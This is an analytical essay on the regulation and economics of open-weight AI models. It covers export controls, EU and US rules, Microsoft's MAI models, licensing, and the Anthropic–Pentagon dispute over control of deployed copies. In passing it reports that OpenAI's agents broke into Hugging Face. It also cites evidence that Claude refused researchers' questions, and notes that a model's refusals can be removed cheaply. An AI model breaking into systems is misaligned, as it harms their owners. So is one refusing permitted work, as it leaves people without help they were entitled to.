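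Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, the stages where a government can affect many people by regulating a few. Existing rules suggest where some of these chokepoints might be.

The supply of advanced chips is the most obvious point of control, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model and few companies make them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of one class of Nvidia chips to China case by case. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them. This kind of control can slow the next open model, but it doesn't affect models that have already been released. It also depends on the government's ability to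 check promises made by companies in another country.

While the developer still has the only copies, a government could also require a test before publication or a license before a private transfer. This is the last point at which an order can keep a dangerous model from everyone, but an American order can't bind a Chinese developer. Controls on hosted access could make distillation harder and so slow the development of open models that depend on it. These controls have the weakest legal basis of the three, for the reasons the Harvard essay gives.

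### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", normally the company that developed a general-purpose model and made it available in Europe. The provider must document the model for regulators, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A partner that puts a licensed copy into its own product has separate duties for that product, but doesn't take over the provider's.

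Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a license that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use.

The European Commission interpreted this strictly in its July 2025 guidelines. A license doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or requires a separate agreement once a product has enough users. MIT and Apache 2.0 qualify. Llama 3.1's license doesn't because of its limit of 700 million users, and Kimi K3's probably doesn't because large resellers have to sign an agreement with Moonshot. A developer that wants to keep some commercial control over its open weights therefore has more paperwork in Europe.

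The exemption doesn't apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Open release doesn't remove these duties, but it makes some of them impossible to perform in full. For example, protecting the weights against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them, and the developer can report only the incidents it learns about.

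The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. It can also demand that a provider withdraw or recall a model. A provider that hosts its model can comply the same day, but one that has published the weights can only take down its own download page, so it has to meet its duty to reduce risks almost entirely before release.

### The one-third test for modifiers

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would document its own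 training data and not the original developer's.

Take a hospital that fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on a billion tokens of medical notes. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for the original training. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the total was

2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ calculations,

which is below the presumption of systemic risk. The hospital would become a provider at a third of that, or about 10²⁴.

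A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use. The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion weights for any one token, so the hospital's run takes

6 × 5.1 billion × 1 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

That is about 21 chip-hours at the same speed, or one thirty-thousandth of the threshold. The hospital would need to train on roughly 33 trillion tokens to become a provider.

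| Modification of gpt-oss-120b | Chip-hours | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's run on a billion tokens | About 21 | 0.001% |
| A million dollars of computing at $2 per chip-hour | 500,000 | 24% |
| Level at which the modifier becomes a provider | 700,000 | 33% |

The middle row is roughly the minimum budget that OpenAI assumed for the attacker in its worst-case study. Someone could spend that much on making gpt-oss more dangerous without becoming its provider. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The test measures a modifier's effort, which is a poor guide to the danger the changes add. It is still a sensible way to spare small companies from paperwork, and it would cover a firm that retrains most of a model. Other laws would still apply to someone who published a version meant for building weapons, but the AI Act's duties for model providers usually would not.

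### American rules at the end of 2026

No US federal law requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary review, in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies that don't take part now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", so the review is not entirely voluntary.

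In August, less than two weeks after the letter from Microsoft and other companies opposing restrictions on open weights, news emerged that some open models would be exempt from the review. Accounts differed on whether these were American or Chinese models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption is for open-weight models made by US companies. This reading is more plausible, because an exemption mainly helps companies that would otherwise have been asked to take part, and the US government has little means of asking Chinese developers. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so nobody outside it can check the wording.

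If Hess is right, the government reviews the American models it could still switch off after release and skips the ones it could not. The administration may think American open models are too far behind the frontier to be dangerous. That was reasonable for most of them in August, but it would be safer to exempt models below a certain capability than to exempt models because they are open. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the opposing case that rules penalizing open models would favor closed ones and leave other countries to lead in open models. Applying the same capability threshold to open and closed models would largely meet this objection.

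Any mandatory license for publishing weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

In November, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (summarized in Uren 2026). The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which all said they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The report warns that the security risks are growing and that ordinary tests might miss them. Uren finds this warning vague, since the same is true of any AI system, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted.

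The report calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, but also for government support of American open models. Developers of those models would get public computing power, shared testing facilities, and federal customers. They would also get "lawful access to American frontier models for training", which amounts to legal distillation. Closed developers would lose some of the commercial control they keep by hosting their models, and Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight the idea.

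State laws deal with the original developer more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has no exemption for open weights. Developers must publish a report when they make a new frontier model available for others to use, copy or modify, so open release and a partner license can both trigger this requirement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure weights they have not released.

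A partner that only runs someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the California law. A company that modifies the model becomes one only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ calculations, a much higher threshold than the EU's in most cases. The original developer therefore still has to report incidents, but the partner has most of the evidence. To get that information, the developer can use the license to require the partner to report incidents to it within a few days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the California law but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, so a developer with customers in both states needs to set a shorter deadline for the partner.

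### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have assessed the risks.

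The institute argues that American open releases are too irregular for companies to plan around, so businesses that want to build on open weights choose Qwen or DeepSeek because they expect a next version. Chinese licenses are also more permissive. Among open models with more than 20 billion weights, 81 percent of the Chinese ones use Apache 2.0 or MIT, compared with 29 percent of the American ones. The institute also cites a case where open weights helped a defender. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analyzing the attack, so it finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

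The institute admits that its plan needs models strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they threaten the laboratories' intellectual property. It believes that such models exist but that the range is narrow. That range could shrink as Chinese models improve, because a model that beats them will be closer to whatever capability makes publication dangerous.

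A release schedule also gives laboratories a reason to prefer lenient evaluators, because they would lose their antitrust protection if they missed a date. The plan would be safer if a failed evaluation automatically postponed the release without penalty, and if the evaluators tested a deliberately modified version of the model. But laboratories could then use the safety exception to avoid releasing anything useful, so someone independent would have to decide whether safety was the real reason for a delay.

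The exchange is also uneven, because a laboratory can't take back its weights if Congress later withdraws the antitrust protection. A company that values secrecy more than cooperation could decline the deal, and the public would then get no open model from it. Agreements among the largest laboratories could also hurt smaller rivals, even if the agreements began as a defense against theft. Limiting the protection to sharing information about specific attacks would reduce this danger.

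### If China restricts its own weights

The Manhattan proposal assumes that China will keep publishing models. By July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports and required companies to start registering exports of them immediately, while the proposal is pending. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says no earlier revision of the list came with such a registration system.

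Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that 23 of the 40 technologies in China's draft controls concern AI. The technical thresholds for models include 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size threshold. The ministry said the controls would not cover access through apps, websites and APIs. The draft would therefore restrict weights but not hosted access, the reverse of the American order in June. Restricting weights is easier to defend legally and more useful for safety, because the restriction applies before copies spread.

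CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models and discusses the implications for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign power. This concern is serious because many national AI projects start from someone else's weights. Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen3 base, and the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen. If China ended open releases, such projects would have to wait for American or European open models, or accept hosted access that a foreign government could cut off.

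One objection, which Thorbecke makes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, is that Beijing is showing it can stop open releases but isn't stopping them now. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, had described a middle course in August, in which China would release basic models freely, review frontier ones, and keep the most sensitive at home. Open release also makes up for some of China's shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers models to design for, so the government has its own reasons to continue.

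A new rule would also leave existing copies unaffected. Singapore could keep running and fine-tuning Qwen3 whatever Beijing decided, so its access would be more secure than that of Fable's customers in June. But it would be left with that version, and would fall further behind each time China withheld a newer one.

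## Competing with the holders of one's own weights

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and builds them into Copilot. Since June 2026 it has also offered models of its own that do some of the same work. A developer that licenses its weights to a large company should expect competition like this, because such a company already has customers and data centers. After an open release, any business with enough chips can compete with the developer by selling the developer's own model.

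### Four ways to gain on the developer

The simplest way to compete with the developer is to sell the same model. A company that runs the weights itself pays only for computing, plus any share it owes the developer. A reseller without a copy has to buy every token from the developer, so it can't profitably charge less than it pays for them.

Since the April 2026 amendment, Microsoft no longer shares its revenue from OpenAI's models with OpenAI, but OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its own revenue, up to the cap, according to Sweezy. Microsoft therefore gets $2 when a customer spends $10 with OpenAI, while OpenAI gets nothing if the customer spends the $10 on its models through Azure instead. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27 percent in October 2025, gives it some reason not to take too many of OpenAI's customers.

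A holder can also study the architecture and code, which it needs to run the weights. They show how the developer arranged the layers and made the model efficient to run, but much less about how to train one. Rivals can learn the same things from published models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on Microsoft's first reasoning model, credits Google's open Gemma 3 for the pattern of the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Five of every six layers cover only the most recent 512 tokens, which saves a lot of computing, and the sixth covers the whole text.

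Distillation doesn't require a copy, but having one helps. A hosted service usually returns only the text of an answer. Someone with the weights can also record the probability the teacher gave to every token it might have chosen. If the teacher gave "doctor" 60 percent and "nurse" 30 percent, the text shows only the word it picked. With the full probabilities, the holder can train the student to minimize

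Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The result is zero only when the two models agree exactly.

Having a copy of the weights also protects the distiller from discovery. Assuming 2,000 tokens per answer, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained of would total 32 billion tokens, or about $1.3 million at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A large company can easily afford that, so the main obstacle is that the developer may notice and close the accounts. The developer can't do this to a company that runs the weights on its own servers.

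Finally, a holder can spend its profits from the model on its own research. This doesn't require a copy of the weights either. Anysphere built its business on an editor that used other companies' hosted models before it based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

| Way to gain | Needs a copy? | What a copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the same model | Yes, except as a reseller | Freedom to set prices from the cost of computing |
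| Learning from the architecture and code | It needs the design and code, which usually come with the weights | The chance to test how the design works |
| Distilling the model | No | Full probabilities, and no account to close |
| Paying for the holder's own research | No | More profit on each sale |

### Microsoft's MAI models

Microsoft announced seven models under the MAI name in June 2026. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token. It scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 95.6 percent for Anthropic's midsize Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bouchard (2026) notes in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that it did worse than Anthropic's models on a standard coding test, and that GPT-5.4 scored twice as high on command-line tasks. Microsoft hadn't trained MAI-Thinking-1 for those tasks, and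 concedes in its own report that the model "doesn't lead the field".

In October Microsoft finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, which uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. Exame reports that the model beat the open models Microsoft chose for its internal tests. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told employees that it was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computation to train.

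Suleyman was more cautious in November, when he published a score on OpenAI's own test. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that the model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, which he called "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. If the figures use natural logarithms, 0.819 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of e^−0.819, or 44 percent. OpenAI's published scores correspond to 40 percent for GPT-4 and about 45 percent or more for its newest models. A good base model needs further training to become a good product, so these scores don't show how well Microsoft's finished models will compete.

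Microsoft AI made more direct comparisons on 17 November, when it launched another seven models:

| Microsoft model | Compared with | Claimed quality | Claimed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Better on one security test | Under 2% per task |

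Gerke cautions in *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic* that the coding figures come from selected tests and may not apply to other tasks. An average of 98 percent can also hide a larger gap on the hardest problems, which may be the ones customers pay most to solve. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 the same month, so GPT-6.1 Sol was already the older version or was about to be.

In August, however, The Decoder reported that outside benchmarks put MAI well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, at roughly the level of DeepSeek V3.2. It also criticized Microsoft for comparing its models with small rivals and with "GPT-5.6", without saying which version or setting it meant. Those results predate the November models, but they are a good reason to wait for outside tests of the newer claims.

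### Replacing OpenAI in Copilot and Office

Microsoft can take business from OpenAI without matching OpenAI's best model, because most office requests don't need a model that capable. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (July 2026) claimed that an MAI model was on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks in Excel. Microsoft had taken a small coding model, trained it further inside GitHub Copilot, and then trained it on Excel tasks. Microsoft runs Excel, so it is also better placed than OpenAI to know which tasks are common.

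The replacement was still partial that month. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft used MAI where it was cheaper or where customers needed their data to stay in a particular place. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic. InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reports that by November Microsoft had added MAI Work Flash, which helps with Excel formulas, Word documents and Teams conversations.

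Microsoft saves money partly by running a small model on older chips. The Decoder argues that Copilot customers are paying the same price for weaker AI. Developers who pay for the coding model by use, however, got a lower price in August. CentrumXP (2026), a Polish technology site, reports that MAI-Code-1.1-Flash cost three-quarters less than the June version, although it used only a quarter less computing. Microsoft therefore either had a large margin on the first version or was willing to earn little on the second.

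Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that every model is replaceable. The ability to switch models also weakens OpenAI's control over safety. If OpenAI delays a model or attaches conditions to it, Microsoft can send more requests to its own MAI models, so Microsoft has less reason to accept those conditions.

### Did OpenAI's weights help Microsoft build MAI?

Microsoft AI said in June, "We don't distill from other labs". According to its technical report, MAI-Thinking-1 learned from 30 trillion tokens of human-written material during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. At this stage, Microsoft used no text that language models had generated for training, and it tried to remove AI-written text from the material it collected. Bouchard points out that this claim is narrower than saying it used no synthetic data at all. In later stages, Microsoft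 distilled earlier versions of its own model and used some artificial practice environments.

Some details fit Microsoft's account. The model had no examples of reasoning to imitate, so it had to learn by trial and reward, and Microsoft struggled to keep this training stable. Bouchard notes that examples from another model would have made the training easier. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples from its R1 model to teach smaller models to reason. But the evidence about Microsoft's training comes from Microsoft itself, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

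Microsoft has a commercial reason to make this claim, because some customers worry about the legal risks of training data. It doesn't object to distillation in general, and it signed the July open letter that defended the practice as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology.

Microsoft could also have learned from OpenAI's architecture and code without distilling anything. The technical report gives little sign of this. It credits published work by Google, Nvidia, DeepSeek and others for the main design choices. The most visible OpenAI component is its publicly available tokenizer. Microsoft had trained its own tokenizers and seen some improvement, but chose OpenAI's because it worked with the company's existing tools. A public report would probably omit any confidential methods Microsoft had used.

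The best evidence that Microsoft benefited from its access to OpenAI comes from Suleyman's October speech. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which relays a Business Insider report, he said Microsoft had compared MAI with OpenAI's models "privately and confidentially", using technical information it had about them. Ordinary customers can't test the base model behind GPT-5.6 or find out how much compute its training used. Microsoft could use this information to judge whether its own training method was falling behind and whether to spend more on it. It is unclear whether Microsoft obtained the information through the license or another part of the partnership.

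The Stack, a technology news site, adds that Microsoft can reuse Maia chips it designed for the OpenAI partnership to run its own models. Microsoft reports that fitting MAI to the newest Maia chip has made it 1.4 times as efficient. Sales of OpenAI's models may also have helped pay for MAI, but Microsoft had plenty of other income and doesn't publish where the research budget came from. Sweezy concludes that OpenAI effectively helped train its biggest rival. Public evidence supports this for chips and technical comparisons, but doesn't show that OpenAI's weights or outputs went into MAI.

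### Apple's agreement with Google

In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and its competitor Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would build its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests that a device can't handle.

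The statement did not say whether Apple would receive Gemini's weights in a form its engineers could open. Bloomberg reported later that month that the companies were also discussing whether to run a future version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, on Google's servers. Google would then keep control of that copy of the weights.

The statement did not mention distillation either. The Information reported in March that Apple had full access to Gemini in its own data centers and could distill it into smaller models, including ones that run on a phone. If this is right, Google has licensed distillation, which Anthropic is trying to stop and Microsoft says it avoided.

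Google may have less to lose than OpenAI would in a similar deal, because Apple mainly uses models to make its devices more attractive, whereas Microsoft competes directly with OpenAI by selling access to models. A good student model could still reduce what Apple needs to buy from Google later. A developer that permits distillation should therefore specify which products may use the student models and whether the partner may sell access to them.

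### How rival hosts push down the price

Two companies that host the same open weights are selling nearly the same product. If one charges $5 for tokens that cost $2 to compute, the other can charge $4 and take its customers. The price tends to fall until it covers little more than chips, power, staff and a normal return on investment. Hosts still differ in speed, reliability and privacy, so their prices can vary.

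Services that route requests between hosts speed up price competition. According to its 2025 documentation, OpenRouter by default chose among reliable hosts with probability proportional to the inverse square of their price, so a host charging $1 was nine times as likely to be the first choice as one charging $3. A license can raise the minimum price if it requires hosts to pay the developer a share, as some hosts of Kimi K3 may do.

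Open models have become widely used this way. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open models, most of them Chinese. This figure excludes companies that run open models on their own machines, so it can understate the use of open weights. It also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, so it can also overstate that use.

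Token share also differs from revenue share. If open models process 60 percent of tokens at $1 per million and closed models process the other 40 percent at $10 per million, closed models still account for 87 percent of revenue.

According to the congressional report that Uren summarizes, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. But the difference can be smaller. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 11 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Pro did at its release. Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task. If the cheaper model uses three times as many, a 30-fold difference per token becomes a 10-fold difference per task.

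The ratio also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from competition between hosts, because the models differ in quality and computing cost. A better measure would compare several hosts' prices for the same model with the cost of running it. Companies that run a model themselves need a different calculation, which the congressional report doesn't include.

### A developer's margin before and after

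All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A developer spends $100 million to train a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run. While it is the only host, the developer charges $10. After it publishes the weights, competition lowers the price to $2.50, total use triples, and the developer keeps 30 percent of the market.

| Over one year | Only the developer hosts | Other hosts serve the same weights |
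|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2.50 |
| Total use | 20 trillion tokens | 60 trillion tokens |
| Developer's sales | 20 trillion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
| Developer's revenue | $200 million | $45 million |
| Developer's computing cost | $40 million | $36 million |
| Left over | $160 million | $9 million |

After publishing the weights, the developer sells almost as many tokens as before, but its revenue minus computing costs falls by 94 percent. It would need about 11 years to recover the training cost, compared with less than a year as the only host, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

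A license fee would help a little. If the other hosts paid the developer 25 cents per million tokens and everyone raised the price by that much, the developer would have $24 million left, assuming use didn't fall. To recover the $100 million in one year, it would need a fee of about $1.52, which would raise the price to about $4 and probably drive some customers away.

Delaying the release would help more. Six months as the only host would leave the developer with $80 million, and six months of competition would add $4.5 million. At the sole-host rate, the 11 days between Moonshot first offering Kimi K3 and its deadline for publishing the weights would be worth less than $5 million.

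The loss is smaller if customers already have a similar open model, because the developer couldn't have charged $10 anyway. This may be one reason companies publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed.

Low prices also affect safety. In the example, each host has 50 cents per million tokens to pay for everything except computing, including filters and staff who investigate abuse. A host that skips these measures can charge less than a more careful one, and the developer can't make that host adopt the measures.

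### Why some companies publish anyway

A company can profit from giving a model away if it sells something people use with it. In the example, publishing the weights raises total spending on computing from $40 million to $120 million a year. The developer gains almost nothing from this if it has to rent its servers, but a company that sells chips or cloud capacity can earn money from the other hosts. Nvidia can benefit from a popular open model even if customers run it on someone else's cloud. Amazon and Microsoft can benefit when customers run it on their clouds. The Decoder adds that a wide choice of models gives Microsoft's customers fewer reasons to leave Azure.

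Meta earns most of its money from advertising. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open release didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's, because selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. He also wanted outside programmers to improve the tools around Llama and make it cheaper to run. The revenue argument holds only while Meta keeps that business model, and in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a hosted model.

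Other companies hope that their model will become a standard. If enough programmers write tools for one family of models and chipmakers tune their software to run it well, the developer's next model can use that work. Microsoft chose OpenAI's tokenizer for MAI, which shows that compatibility can outweigh a small gain in performance. But a standard can also help a competitor. The tokenizer made MAI easier to fit into Microsoft's existing tools, and Microsoft is now using MAI to replace OpenAI's models in its products.

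## Ending a partnership when the partner keeps the weights

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models runs through 2032. When OpenAI announced in April 2026 that the license was no longer exclusive, it gave that end date but didn't say what happens to Microsoft's copies afterward. By the time the license ends, Microsoft will have run OpenAI's models for more than a decade and built products on them that its customers depend on. It may also have fine-tuned versions of its own. The private contract may cover what happens to all of these models. If it doesn't, the companies will have to negotiate those terms when Microsoft already has the models it wants to keep.

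### What the two sides have to settle

If the contract doesn't cover some aspect of how the partnership ends, general law applies. The table gives the usual results in the United States, though courts have rarely applied these rules to model weights.

| | What normally happens if the contract is silent |
|---|---|
| New versions | The developer owes none after the license ends |
| Existing copies | The partner loses permission to run them, but may have no duty to delete them |
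| Derivative models | The partner keeps its own additions, but may need permission to use the original weights mixed in with them |
| Outputs used for training | The partner keeps them, along with any model it trained on them |
| Logs | Whoever has them keeps them, within the limits of privacy law |
| Staff knowledge | Employees may use their general skills anywhere, but not the other company's trade secrets |

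The copies the partner already has are the most urgent problem. A partner that runs the model after the license expires infringes the developer's copyright, if the developer has one, and probably misuses a trade secret. Storing the weights without running them may not be illegal. If the contract requires deletion, the developer can enforce that requirement without having to prove copyright infringement or trade secret misuse.

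Logs matter because people often discover misuse late. If one of the partner's customers used the model to plan an attack, the evidence may be in prompts that the partner is free to erase once the license ends. The contract can require the partner to keep flagged conversations for a year or two, which protects the evidence without storing every customer's data.

Many technology contracts include a "residuals" clause, which lets employees reuse whatever they remember from the other side's confidential information. An engineer can't memorize billions of weights but can easily remember how a developer solved a training problem. A developer that wants to protect its methods should refuse the clause or exclude training methods from it.

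### Cutting off a hosted customer

OpenAI decided to end its partnership with Cursor, which never had a copy of the weights. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, the maker of the rival Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding program on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

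OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but said it would not provide new models during that period. Cursor's users had some protection because they could have paid OpenAI directly and entered their own API keys in the editor. European law offered them little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not when the provider ends the service.

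OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but it described those protections only vaguely. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

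OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may want the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX may want OpenAI as a customer for its data centers. The threat may also have worked, getting OpenAI the terms it wanted. Whatever the reason, OpenAI could still choose on the last day because Cursor had no weights to keep. OpenAI could not have taken back the text and code its models had already produced for Cursor, which may be why the new terms cover outputs.

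### A copy the developer can't switch off

Anthropic was in a much weaker position in its dispute with the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used special versions of Claude obtained through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms banned their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful, and Anthropic refused to drop the two bans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

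A Pentagon memo justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Two courts therefore had to consider what a developer can do to a model a customer already runs. In April, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not see into deployed models, had no technical means of controlling them and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, relaying an Associated Press report, adds that the filing concerned classified military networks.

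The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon deploys it. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the program can't block anything. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

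Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress its lack of control, since its defense depended on that point. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government, which runs the systems, dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the models after deployment. The technical finding that Anthropic lacked this control is therefore fairly reliable.

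On 25 September, however, the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different supply-chain law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that this law required no hostile intent, and that the court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

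The courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Anthropic could influence the next version it would deliver, but it had no access to the one in use. The California court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably not have found out, and it could not have withdrawn the model.

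Although the customer ended this partnership, the Pentagon still gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A government can also refuse to let a supplier leave. Before the ban, Hegseth threatened to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense.

OpenAI says it negotiated more control in its own Pentagon contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment, with safeguards that OpenAI runs and its own security-cleared staff "in the loop". If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI could still switch the system off. Dario Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted by the California court, though he reportedly wrote it hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company.

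### Stopping updates, refusing keys and terminating the license

A developer that wants its partner to stop using a licensed copy can start by withholding new versions, which requires only a contract that lets it suspend delivery. But the partner's copy keeps working, and the developer can no longer correct its flaws. A developer worried about safety might therefore stop delivering more capable models but still offer corrected versions of the old ones.

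Refusing keys has a much stronger effect. Confidential computing can make the partner's machines require a new key from the developer every day, in which case the model stops within a day of a refusal. The partner has to accept this arrangement before it receives the weights, and the method fails if anyone at the partner has ever obtained a decrypted copy. Refusing keys without good grounds could also be expensive, because the partner could sue for lost income from its products.

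Termination for breach ends the partner's legal permission to use the weights, but the file stays on the partner's servers. The developer needs evidence of a serious breach, and contracts commonly require written notice and time for the partner to fix the problem, often 30 days. If a court later decides the breach was minor, the termination may itself break the contract. The partner's duties to delete the weights and keep secrets should survive termination, as should the developer's audit right.

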